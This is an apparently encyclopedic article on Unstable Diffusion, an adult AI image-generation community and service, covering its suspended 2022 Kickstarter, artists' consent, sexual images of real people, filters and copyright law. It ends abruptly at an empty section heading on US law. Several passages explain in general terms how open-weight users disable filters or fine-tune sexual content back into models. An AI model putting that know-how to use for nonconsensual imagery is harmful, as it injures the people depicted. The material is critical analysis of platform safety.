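# Unstable Diffusion: disputes over artists' consent, images of real people and the safety of children

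## What Unstable Diffusion is and how the dispute began

Unstable Diffusion is an online community, and later a company, that makes AI image generators for adult content. It began in August 2022 as a subreddit (a themed forum on the website Reddit), soon moved to the chat platform Discord, and opened a paid web service in 2023. Its members built on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that the London company Stability AI also released in August 2022. In December 2022 the group tried to raise money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for a model with fewer limits. Artists protested, and Kickstarter suspended the campaign after twelve days. Critics' objections concern artists' consent, sexual images of real people, and the safety of children, and all of them depend on how image models learn and who controls a model after its release.

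### How an image model learns

A text-to-image model learns to turn a typed description into a picture from its training data, a large collection of images with captions. In *Synthetic Horrors*, an essay about Unstable Diffusion, the novelist Ned Beauman (2024) writes that Stable Diffusion's training set contained more than two billion images.

Training begins by shrinking each image with an autoencoder. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Getty v Stability AI Appendix A* (2025) defines an autoencoder as a system that can encode an image from "pixel space" into "latent space" and decode it back again. It replaces the full grid of pixels with a much shorter set of numbers and can rebuild the picture from them. The training software then mixes random noise into those numbers, sometimes a little, sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture survives. A neural network receives the noisy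 numbers and the caption and estimates what the noise was. The software compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) so that the next estimate is slightly closer.

In symbols, if z is the compressed image and ε the random noise, the noisy version at step t is

z_t = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t rises. The network produces an estimate ε̂ from z_t, t and the caption, and training drives down the average squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

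The captions let the network link words to appearances. It can estimate the noise in a blurred picture of a horse much better if it has learned what pictures captioned "horse" tend to look like. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and a user's description. It estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this for a few dozen steps until an image emerges.

The finished model is a file of parameters that can run without the training images, but what it draws well depends heavily on what those images showed. Early users who wanted nudes got extra limbs and misplaced breasts. Beauman found one member of Unstable Diffusion who estimated that only about one in ten of their images came out without something horribly wrong.

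Fine-tuning is the usual remedy. It continues the same training from the finished parameters, using a smaller set of images chosen for a purpose such as improving anatomy or reproducing a style of drawing. The finished parameters already encode a great deal about light, pose and texture, so the extra training costs far less than the original run, and a group of volunteers can afford it. In 2022 researchers at Google and Boston University published a technique that teaches a model one particular subject from only three to five pictures.

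The starting model still matters. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares generations of Stable Diffusion by searching for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" among the material that users had built on each. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the usual label for nude or sexual content.) The 1.x versions returned at least 179,345 results. The 2.x versions, whose training data Stability AI had filtered to remove NSFW images, returned 128. Changes in the models' architecture or in users' tastes may account for some of that gap, but it is very large. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, had answered complaints about the filtered version by pointing out that users could fine-tune NSFW content back in. These figures suggest that hardly anyone did, and that most users kept using models trained on such images from the start.

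### Why the maker cannot enforce its rules

OpenAI runs its image generator, DALL-E, on its own servers, so it can refuse requests. At the time of Beauman's essay, its content policy banned "sexual acts" and "bodily fluids", among much else. Stability AI instead released Stable Diffusion with open weights, publishing the model's learned parameters for anyone to download, run and alter.

A filter is software that blocks certain requests or finished images. It is usually separate from the model's parameters, which work just as well without it. Someone who runs a copy at home can therefore choose whether to keep the filter, and can also fine-tune the parameters. Stability AI's licence bans illegal uses, but the company has to enforce it through the courts because it cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer.

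*Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models from each of two model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, as of June 2024. The study ran 50 prompts, covering sexual content, violence and public figures, 20 times each on every model. The models lacked refusal behaviour. The study tested the models on their own, and an operator who offers one through a website can still add checks.

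Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, drew the same contrast in a report that Fortune (2023) carried that October. He said companies with closed models appeared to have been more successful at blocking misuse.

A maker also cannot take back a model after releasing it. Fortune (2023) reported in December that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI says it did not release itself, was still built into other applications, even though newer versions made harmful content much harder to produce. Fine-tuned models also persist. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traces the models that users of the message board 4chan shared for making sexual images of people. Of 4,216 working links, 1,451 led to models that their publishers described as NSFW, and 98.7% of those were on a single public platform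 that archives models that other sites have removed.

Beauman concludes that free downloads make Stable Diffusion "ungovernable". That is true of the copies on people's own machines, but much less true of a hosted service, where the company that owns the servers sees the requests and can refuse them. Unstable Diffusion has been at once a meeting place for people who run their own copies and a business with servers, and any rules it sets for the business apply only to its own systems.

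### From a subreddit to Kickstarter

The subreddit opened within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, when some users had already worked out how to make pornography with the model. On Discord, the group added a bot that generated images from members' typed requests, so people without a powerful computer could take part. Beauman describes the server as part art gallery and part research laboratory. Members posted pictures in sections for different tastes, discussed at length how to get better results, and kept one section, Synthetic Horrors, for the most memorable failures. He says the server had more than 400,000 users. His essay came out in April 2024, but in it he refers to a 2022 film as last year's, so the count may well date from 2023.

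Arman Chaudhry became the group's chief executive. On its Kickstarter page, the group presented itself as a grassroots effort "to reject the limiting rules of corporate AI companies", a line that Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* quoted. A moderator of the Discord server told The Decoder, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything", and argued that new artistic tools should not be either. The analogy has some force against filters, but it doesn't address training data, because a brush doesn't depend on other people's pictures to work.

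The immediate cause of the campaign was Stability AI's release in November 2022 of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images. On its campaign page, Unstable Diffusion complained that the last company to release open image models had given in to investors and put out a "heavily neutered version" of its earlier work. The group proposed to build a replacement itself.

The Kickstarter campaign opened on 9 December 2022. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reported from the campaign page a goal of $25,000 and a plan to train on 75 million images. The campaign promised open-source models that would let "a billion people" make art from imagination alone, and compared this to the invention of the printing press. It said much less about pornography. CBR quoted an aim to build a model that could "better handle human anatomy", and Kotaku's writer thought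 the page was carefully worded to avoid stating the project's purpose.

Within two days of the launch, artists had objected both to theft of their work and to the potential for nonconsensual pornography of real people. In a post that Game World Observer reproduced, the illustrator Karla Ortiz asked on 10 December whether Kickstarter would allow a project whose main premise was generating "(potentially non consensual) porn" and whose selling point was that people could steal from the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. The next day, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen accused Kickstarter of "enabling blatant theft" and of funding a tool that could create nonconsensual pornography, Kotaku Australia reported.

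People kept contributing regardless, and by the time Kickstarter stopped the campaign on 21 December, 867 backers had pledged $56,177, according to CBR. That was more than twice the goal, and an average of about $65 per backer.

None of the backers paid, because Kickstarter had not yet collected any money. The forum user darjr, in *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, posted a notice in which Kickstarter's Trust and Safety team told a backer that Kickstarter had cancelled their $30 pledge and would not charge them. Kotaku's statement that backers got refunds is therefore slightly inaccurate.

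In the notice, Kickstarter said that it suspends projects on strong evidence of misrepresentation or another breach of "the letter or spirit" of its rules, and that it may also act over unresolved intellectual property disputes. It did not tell backers which of these applied, said it does not comment further on suspensions, and never publicly named a rule that the project had broken. On the same day, its chief executive, Everette Taylor, published a statement on AI art that said the company was considering artists' consent and the risk of harm. Kotaku read the remarks about harm as a response to the criticism of Unstable Diffusion, which is only a guess, though a reasonable one given the timing.

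Unstable Diffusion responded that night. It called the decision a "capitulation to a loud subset of artists", asked supporters to donate through its own website, and promised to fight artists who were "lobbying to make all AI art illegal". In the posts above, Ortiz and Andersen had asked only for Kickstarter to drop one campaign.

### The paid service, and whether it still runs

After losing Kickstarter, the group still opened its web service in 2023, with a generator that ran in the browser and charged for heavier use. Chaudhry later said that the group had raised $30,000 to build the web app, a little over half of what the Kickstarter backers had pledged, and that the service was producing more than 500,000 images a day. That is nearly six images a second, which is plausible for a community of that size, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figure.

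In *Black Pudding*, the film scholar Aurélie Petit fed written descriptions of a lost animated film from 1969 to three image generators, including Unstable Diffusion, for a project she first showed in 2024. The three tools produced 90 images. She describes Unstable Diffusion as having a dataset of more than 30 million photographs, and quotes Chaudhry's wish for creativity to thrive "without undue constraints". But the price of credits, the available styles and the content rules limited what she could make across the three platforms. Every woman Unstable Diffusion generated for her had pale skin.

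Petit's project is also the latest reliable evidence that the service was working. The only source for 2026 is *Unstable Diffusion AI*, a marketing blog page by Plisio, which sells payment processing to online merchants. It lists subscriptions from $14.99 to $59.99 a month and reports that in April 2026 the group had 149 paying patrons and received about $1,998 a month on Patreon, where supporters pay creators monthly. The page is weak support for either claim, and no reliable source confirms whether the group or its service still operates.

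The Patreon figure also conflicts with a headline reporting that Patreon had removed the group. No reliable account gives a date or reason for the removal. 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon* concerns other sellers on the site, so it does not resolve the conflict. Patreon may have removed the page and later restored it, or one of the two reports may be wrong.

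Objections to Unstable Diffusion have continued since the end of the campaign that provoked them. Artists object that the group planned to train its models on their work without permission. Critics also say its tools could produce nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's agreement. The most serious accusation is that a generator built for pornography could produce sexualized images of minors.

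## Training on artists' work without permission

An artist who posts a painting online agrees to let strangers look at it. Artists and the makers of image models disagree about whether that also allows people to copy the painting into a training set, generate new pictures in the same style by typing in the artist's name, or make pornography this way, which then becomes associated with the artist.

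An illustrator might post pictures of dragons and knights on a portfolio site so that game studios will hire her. Agreeing to display them doesn't mean she agrees to other uses, and she may object to each for a different reason. She may object to training because a company would profit from her pictures and pay her nothing. She may object to people using her name to generate images in her style, because a studio that can do this has less reason to hire her. Even if she never loses a job to the software, she may object to having her name linked with pornography, because clients who search for her would find it.

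In November 2022 DeviantArt, a site where artists show and sell work, launched an image generator called DreamUp, built on Stable Diffusion. *Creatives Fight Back*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a form through which artists could add their names to a list of blocked phrases. This stops people from imitating those artists by name on DreamUp, but Stable Diffusion has already learned from whatever was in its training data.

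A model can learn from a painter's pictures and still not respond to the painter's name. This happened by accident with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a request no longer gave them pictures that looked like his. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI said the company had not removed artists' work from the training data. It had replaced CLIP, the component that links typed words to images, with a version trained on the work of far fewer artists.

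### The plan for 75 million images

Unstable Diffusion's campaign page was specific about what it wanted. Game World Observer (2022) quoted the breakdown: about 25 million anime and cosplay images, about 25 million artistic images from ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, and about 25 million photographs. The three named sites all host artists' portfolios. Somebody also drew the anime, so artists' work probably made up well over a third of the planned set. (The people in the photographs have their own grounds for objecting.)

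The group said $25,000 would pay for training on all of this, which is about a thirtieth of a cent per image and leaves nothing for licences. Even if the group had spent everything backers eventually pledged on licensing the 25 million portfolio images alone, artists would have received less than a quarter of a cent per image.

Two of the three sites were already acting to restrict this kind of use. DeviantArt prohibited training AI models on the images it hosted, according to *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects*, a Voicebot report. ArtStation announced in December that it would change its terms to let artists bar AI from using their work, 80 Level reported.

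No source shows that Unstable Diffusion carried out its plan to train a model on those 75 million images, and Kickstarter never collected the money. Aurélie Petit later described a dataset of more than 30 million photographs, which differs from the planned one in both size and content. The complaint about the campaign is therefore about what the group said it intended to do. But the group's existing tools ran on Stable Diffusion, which had also been trained on artists' work without permission, so dropping the plan would not have resolved the artists' objection.

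### The artists' case

Critics argue that posting a picture is not consent to training. Kalensky, an artist with an ArtStation page, compared the opposite view to saying that anything on display in a shop is up for grabs, and wanted training to be opt-in only. The comparison is imperfect, because training doesn't take the painting away from its owner, but it does illustrate the narrower point that failing to object isn't the same as agreeing. Futurism's *No artist gave consent to have their art used* reported that artists who covered ArtStation with a protest logo that winter complained that they had neither consented nor been paid. They were factually right about Stable Diffusion, and nothing in the campaign text that the press quoted suggests that Unstable Diffusion meant to ask for permission either.

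The artists also argue that the model's makers take something valuable. Unstable Diffusion's own plan is good evidence for this, because the group looked for "high quality" images on sites where professionals keep their best work.

Imitation is another harm, and Rutkowski is the standard example. His name became one of the most common style requests in Stable Diffusion. According to York University's *Open-Source AI-Generated Art Raises Concerns Amongst Artists*, he first thought this was useful publicity, until web searches showed him that his name was becoming attached to work he had not made. An artist in that position can lose commissions to the imitations and become unable to show a client which work is really theirs.

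Karla Ortiz probably overstated her case when she called stealing from Rutkowski the project's main sales pitch. The campaign passages that Game World Observer, 80 Level and Kotaku quoted promise "diverse and controllable artistic styles" but don't name him. Her worry was still reasonable, even if the page never advertised imitating him, because a model trained on millions of portfolio images could well have restored the imitations that stopped working in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

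Using artists' names to generate pornography harms them further. Gupta (2022), in *Unstable Diffusion*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, pointed out that users learn that certain artists' names improve the look of sexual images. Artists who would never want to be associated with such material become "collateral damage". Gupta studied discussions on Reddit rather than the Discord server and gives no figures, so his column shows how the harm arises but not how often. This harm is also the easiest of these to reduce, since an operator can block artists' names without retraining the model. No available account shows Unstable Diffusion doing so.

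Ortiz addressed all of this to Kickstarter rather than to the group, and asked whether the company would "protect creators and the public". Her conclusion also depends on the assumption that a platform shares responsibility for what it helps to fund. Kickstarter accepted this in its reply.

### The group's replies

The Discord moderator who compared image models to an artist's brush was responding to Stability AI's filtering, not to the artists. The moderator also argued that restrictive rules stop these systems from becoming useful tools, and that the next generation of artists will depend on such tools. This is a serious argument against the complaint about pornography. Artists have always made erotic pictures, some of them in other people's styles, and nobody holds their tools responsible. A user who makes something harmful with an image model is likewise responsible for it.

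The argument for allowing training on artists' work depends on a claim about how models learn. Stability AI made such a claim in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a 2023 paper for the US House of Representatives. The company wrote that its image models learn what fur or ripples look like, and neither store the original works nor stitch them together. As evidence, it offered a generated hand with nine fingers, since a program that looked up pictures of hands would have found five. On this view, a model studies paintings roughly as an art student does, and students don't ask permission to look at them.

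The nine-fingered hand is good evidence that the model wasn't looking up a picture. It doesn't show that models never reproduce one, and the same paper concedes that a model can overrepresent elements of a particular image. More importantly, even if the learning argument shows that training takes nothing from artists, they still did not agree to it. The argument will satisfy people who think permission matters only when something is taken, but not those who think artists should decide how their work is used.

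In its statement after the suspension, the group said it was "defending the freedom to create" against an "increasingly well-funded and organized lobby". Its argument is better than that wording suggests, because if every image in a training set needs a licence, only companies with large archives or a lot of money can build image models. Shutterstock, for example, was bringing OpenAI's generator onto its platform with some form of compensation for contributing artists, which a group with $25,000 could not come close to affording. A strict consent rule could leave adult artists and hobbyists able to make only what those companies permit.

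That argument concerns the drawbacks of requiring permission, and it is relevant to Ortiz's conclusion that Kickstarter should have stepped in. It is not evidence that artists had consented, or that imitation does them no harm. The charge that artists were lobbying to ban all AI art also does not apply to people like Kalensky, who asked for an opt-in system.

### Opt-outs and payment

No available source reports that Unstable Diffusion offered artists an opt-out or payment. In December 2022, by contrast, the startup Spawning announced that Stability AI would take account of artists' opt-outs when training Stable Diffusion 3, and by the March deadline artists had withdrawn about 80 million images, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. That is slightly more than the set Unstable Diffusion had planned, but only about 4% of a collection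 as large as the one used to train the original Stable Diffusion.

Opting out is a poor substitute for consent. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* argues that it shifts the burden from developers to artists, who have to find and mark their own pictures. Opting out of Stable Diffusion 3 also did not affect earlier versions, which groups like Unstable Diffusion could keep running and fine-tuning. Mostaque said that removing content from a trained model is difficult and that adding it is much easier.

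### Kickstarter's two questions

On the day of the suspension, Kickstarter's Everette Taylor published *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, which set out two questions for deciding whether such projects belonged on the site.

The question about artists was "Is a project copying or mimicking an artist's work?" Taylor wrote that the company had to look beyond straightforward copyright claims, to images in training data "without the knowledge, attribution, or consent of creators". This is a moral standard, since a project could fail it without breaking any law. Unstable Diffusion's plan clearly fails it, but so does almost everything else made with Stable Diffusion in 2022, because Taylor's wording covers the data behind any AI software that a project uses. Applying the standard consistently would have meant removing many other projects.

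The other question, narrower in effect, was "Does a project exploit a particular community or put anyone at risk of harm?" Taylor added that Kickstarter sometimes has to consider intentions beyond a project's stated purpose. That fits this campaign, whose page talked about human anatomy and hardly mentioned porn. But the only rule he cited prohibits promoting discrimination or intolerance towards marginalized groups, which has little to do with sexual images of a particular person. He didn't object to pornography as such. He described these as things the company was considering and said its decisions might change.

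Kickstarter's rules on AI became more definite on 29 August 2023, when the policy set out in *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) took effect. The policy did not ban AI, but it required anyone raising money to develop an AI tool to disclose the data they intended to use and how its sources handled consent and credit. If those sources had no safeguard such as an opt-in or an opt-out, Kickstarter was "unlikely to allow the project". Human moderators would review submissions, and backers would see the disclosures on the project page.

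Kickstarter's policy is clearer than Taylor's questions but weaker in one respect. Its introduction mentions obtaining permission for any artist's work that a project references, but its rule for developers accepts an opt-out, which treats artists who don't object as having agreed. A new version of the 2022 campaign would have to explain how it handled consent. It would probably be rejected if it planned to take everything from three portfolio sites, but it might be accepted if it excluded only the artists who had objected. The published summary also doesn't cover Taylor's question about harm, so Kickstarter would have to rely on its general rules for that.

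### What the law allows

Gupta called training without consent a "blatant violation" of intellectual property rights. He may be right that it is wrong, but as of late 2026 US courts have not settled whether it is illegal.

The dispute there is about fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. When they assess purpose, they mainly consider whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of substituting for the original.

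In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their language models. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) stressed that both rulings were narrow and depended on their facts. Judge William Alsup also held that Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, according to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026). The judges disagreed about whether competition from new, non-infringing AI content counts as market harm, a question that matters to artists like Rutkowski. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that Alsup refused to count it, while Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that it could count but found that the authors suing Meta had not proved it. The US Copyright Office had reported that May that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according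 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on training AI with copyrighted work, and it ruled against the developer. It held that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search tool. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best". The court found infringement even though Ross had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's summaries. It also held that Ross could not justify the copying on the ground that free alternatives would have taken more work: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use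 Looks Past the Model*).

The judges stressed that Ross's case did not involve generative AI, but their reasoning still suggests how a court might approach a plan like Unstable Diffusion's. It would ask what the model was for and whose market it entered. A generator that sells erotic drawings competes quite directly with people who draw them for a living. It competes much less with a painter of book covers, so its pornographic purpose could weaken that painter's claim of market harm, even though it makes the moral complaint more serious.

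In a larger case, Judge Sidney Stein in New York must now decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. He accepted 56 outside briefs in November 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative and that a working market in licences already exists. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) replies that training is highly transformative and that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. If Sag is right, the group has a stronger case for the freedom to create, at least in court.

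In Britain, Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court in 2025 that Stability AI had infringed its copyright, and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In the American case closest to this dispute, Sarah Andersen and other visual artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt, but not Unstable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024, but said they depended on whether the artists' works exist inside the models in some form, as the New York University journal JIPEL reported. The hearing on whether he can decide the case without a trial is now set for 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). Even a complete win on copyright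 would give artists little beyond control over training, because copyright protects particular pictures and not a style. An artist who objects to seeing their name on pornography would need another kind of law, or a service willing to block the name.

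## Explicit images of real people and the group's filters

A person whose face appears in generated pornography has a complaint that doesn't depend on copyright. *A.I. race prompts fears of deepfake porn proliferating* (Hadero, 2023) tells the story of Noelle Martin, an Australian lawyer, who had found fake pornography of herself about ten years earlier. She spent years asking websites to remove it. Some never answered, and others took the images down, but she soon found them online again. Rochman (2025), in *"Unwilling Avatars" revisited*, lists post-traumatic stress, depression, isolation and lost job opportunities among the effects on victims, most of whom are women.

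The definition of nonconsensual intimate imagery covers making a sexual image of someone without their consent as well as sharing it, so an image the user never shares still counts. It is harder to decide whether a person is identifiable when software generates the face, and whether they consented when the software was trained on images of people who had agreed to something else.

### Three hard cases

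The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a criminal offence that covers "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of an identifiable individual, made with software or other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. A face, a likeness or a recognizable feature such as a birthmark can identify someone.

If a user generates a naked likeness of a film star without typing her name, viewers can identify her just as easily as if he had typed it, because they see only the picture. The image fits the general definition, and if it looks like a photograph, it also fits the Act's. A cartoon of her would fit only the general definition. A rule against naming people in requests therefore misses some of the images it is meant to stop.

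A generator might by chance produce a face that a woman's colleagues take for hers, even though the user had no real person in mind. Some adult generators carry a disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental, which would be true in this case but wouldn't help her much. The fairest answer is probably that the image becomes nonconsensual once somebody who knows about the resemblance keeps it online or shares it, and that nobody has wronged her before then. The Act seems to lead to roughly the same result, since it applies to people who "knowingly publish" a forgery, although the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* points out that Congress defined neither word.

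The most difficult case is an adult performer who agreed to appear in a film and whose stills from it were later used to train a model. If the model blends her images with thousands of others and draws a body that nobody could recognize, the result is not nonconsensual intimate imagery, though she can still object to unlicensed training, as the illustrators do. If the model reproduces her face in a scene she never performed, the image is nonconsensual intimate imagery, because she agreed only to the original film.

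Her legal position is weaker than that suggests. The Act excludes anything that the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. She could argue that she never exposed the invented scene, but a defendant could answer that she had sold images of the same body. According to the law firm C.A. Goldberg's *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, it is also unclear whether the Act protects a woman when someone puts another woman's face on her body.

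Unstable Diffusion's planned training set would have raised these questions on a large scale, because cosplay pictures, like the photographs, show real people. A cosplayer who posts a picture of her costume has agreed to much less than the performer has.

### The group's rules and the look-alikes

GAMINGbible reported that one of the Discord server's administrators called the server an "ethical" space that would block requests for named individuals, deepfakes, child pornography and excessive gore. Arman Chaudhry, the chief executive, claimed that the group had an "aggressive filter and moderation system". Both descriptions come from people who ran the service, and no written rules from the group's own website are available to compare with them.

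Written rules would matter here because hard cases depend on the exact wording. For example, the video generator Luma AI's *Content Policy* prohibits showing any real person in a sexualized context without "explicit, freely given, and documented consent". This covers images that resemble a real person even if the user's prompt didn't name them, and it requires the user to show that the person agreed. The administrator's rule on named individuals does neither. The rule on deepfakes might cover such images, depending on what the group meant by "deepfakes".

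Business Insider reported that the service produced look-alikes of Donald Trump and the actor Chris Hemsworth. Chaudhry blamed a bug that had disabled the filter for some users.

A look-alike of Trump is not necessarily explicit, so this is evidence that the service could depict real people, but not that it had made pornography of them. Chaudhry's explanation is plausible, because a filter can fail while the model keeps working. But it also implies that the model had learned both men's faces, and that only a separate filter was supposed to keep users from generating them. "Some users" could mean a handful of people or nearly half the customers.

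Trump and Hemsworth are among the easiest faces for a filter to recognize. *Facial Recognition*, a user's post on the feedback board of the model-sharing site Civitai, describes how moderators there used face-recognition software and human judgment to quickly catch images of very famous people. Images of less famous people, especially those from outside the English-speaking world, could get through even when another user reported them, because the moderators didn't recognize the person shown. Fixing Chaudhry's bug would not have helped a filter recognize less famous people.

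### How much misuse can anyone show?

It is much less clear how often members of Unstable Diffusion made sexual images of real people. Gupta wrote that users of the Discord server had "wreaked havoc", but he says he studied Reddit instead, so his claim is weak evidence about the server. His stronger argument is that a bot in a chat server lets people with no technical skill make images, and feedback from other members helps them improve quickly, whatever they are trying to make. On Reddit he found users trading advice on avoiding safety controls and on preserving their work in case the server got banned.

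Reddit banned r/unstablediffusion, along with several other forums for AI pornography, under its rule against nonconsensual intimate media. The ban is more direct evidence than Gupta's, since Reddit could see what people had posted, but it doesn't show how many of the images were of real people. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, in 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against all pornography, listed Unstable Diffusion among software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that could produce such images. The listing is evidence of what the software could do, and the group's general opposition to pornography gives it little reason to draw fine distinctions.

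No available evidence links Unstable Diffusion to the deepfake pornography site involved in a well-known scandal in January 2023, a month after the Kickstarter dispute. The streamer Atrioc accidentally showed viewers that he had the site open in his browser, with fake images of fellow Twitch streamers. Hadero's report on the scandal doesn't mention Unstable Diffusion.

### Is an unreliable filter worth having?

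Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, judged that this kind of moderation cannot be made reliable. He is almost certainly right if "reliable" means that nothing gets through. An unreliable filter might still prevent harm, though, and an example with invented numbers can help show whether it does.

Chaudhry gave a figure of 500,000 images a day. If one request in a thousand were for a sexual image of a real person and the filter stopped 95% of those, it would block 475 images a day and miss 25, which is about 9,000 missed images a year. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

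A hosted service can counter repeated attempts to get past its filters by inspecting each finished image before showing it and suspending an account after several blocked attempts. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* explained that when people generated images on Civitai's website in 2023, the company OctoML received their prompts and ran the model on Amazon's servers. Either Civitai or OctoML could have refused a request. No company can do so when a model runs on a user's own computer, where even Stability AI's filter, which blurred pictures when it detected nudity, was optional.

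The best real-world comparison is between OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the first versions of Stable Diffusion, both from 2022. OpenAI filtered its training images, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and checked the results. Researchers still got some sexual content out of it. But in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Max Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale, whereas Stable Diffusion became a standard tool for making them. This is good evidence that imperfect safeguards help, but Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2, and from then on anyone who wanted such images had little reason to try to get past OpenAI's filters.

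That reservation leads to the main objection, that one company's caution achieves nothing if users can go to a less careful one. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that many offenders are teenagers with little skill, who may give up if making the images becomes harder. They also cite research on film and music piracy, which found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the files. The analogy is loose, since a film pirate can buy the film instead, while a fake nude has no legitimate version. But the research does support the narrower claim that inconvenience changes what casual users do.

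Filters on names are least useful for people who are not celebrities, who may now need protection most. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 41 days of posts from 4chan's board for adult requests in early 2026 and identified 24,105 generated sexual images and videos. It found that 55.8% of these showed people who were not celebrities, and that about three quarters of the requests were for such people. Demand for images of private people is clearly large, even though the classifier that separated them from celebrities was only 88% accurate on a test set. The study compares the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research, but this comparison probably exaggerates the change, because a major earlier study covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets.

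Models in the Stable Diffusion family made 42.4% of the images in which software had generated the whole scene. The study didn't examine Unstable Diffusion's own service, so this figure is evidence only about the models. A model usually can't draw a private person from her name, because it has never learned what she looks like, so somebody has to supply a photograph. For her, whether a hosted service accepts photographs of strangers probably matters more than how many names it blocks.

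Developers can also make the model itself less useful for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues recommend removing sexual images from the training data and then training the finished model to resist learning them again. One such method resisted 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. None of the ten developers of popular open video models they examined reported testing what their models could produce after fine-tuning. The researchers' usage figures are limited because they use all sexual content as a proxy for nonconsensual content.

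These measures are also useless to a company that sells pornography, because they remove what it sells. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs much the same abilities to draw a consenting adult as to draw one who never agreed. An adult image generator therefore has to rely more on its filters than DALL-E did. Running the model on its own servers doesn't guarantee that a company's filters will be good. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the hosted AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, made up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour with its photo-editing feature.

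### When a platform bans real people

In May 2025 Civitai announced that "real-person likeness content is no longer permitted". The ban covered both private and famous people, whether or not the content was sexual. Unlike a narrower rule, it doesn't require moderators to decide whether an AI model of an actress is meant for pornography or whether she agreed to it, but it also bans a good deal of harmless material.

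Civitai wrote that it had to comply to remain accessible to the public and keep offering creators ways to earn money. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media reported pressure from payment processors as well as new legislation, and expected the ban to hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography "at least temporarily". Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted both pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Unstable Diffusion, which charged for adult images, had at least as much reason as Civitai to worry about pressure from its card processor.

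The qualification "temporarily" was sensible, because users soon uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated complaints, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Their finding suggests that any one ban is unlikely to end the trade. Kamachee and colleagues' argument requires only that a ban stop some casual users, which is compatible with that finding.

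Stability AI also tightened its rules, prohibiting people from using its models to generate sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its hosted generator. The rule forbids what had been Unstable Diffusion's whole business. It is uncertain whether it binds everyone who obtained older versions of the models under earlier terms.

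### What US law covers

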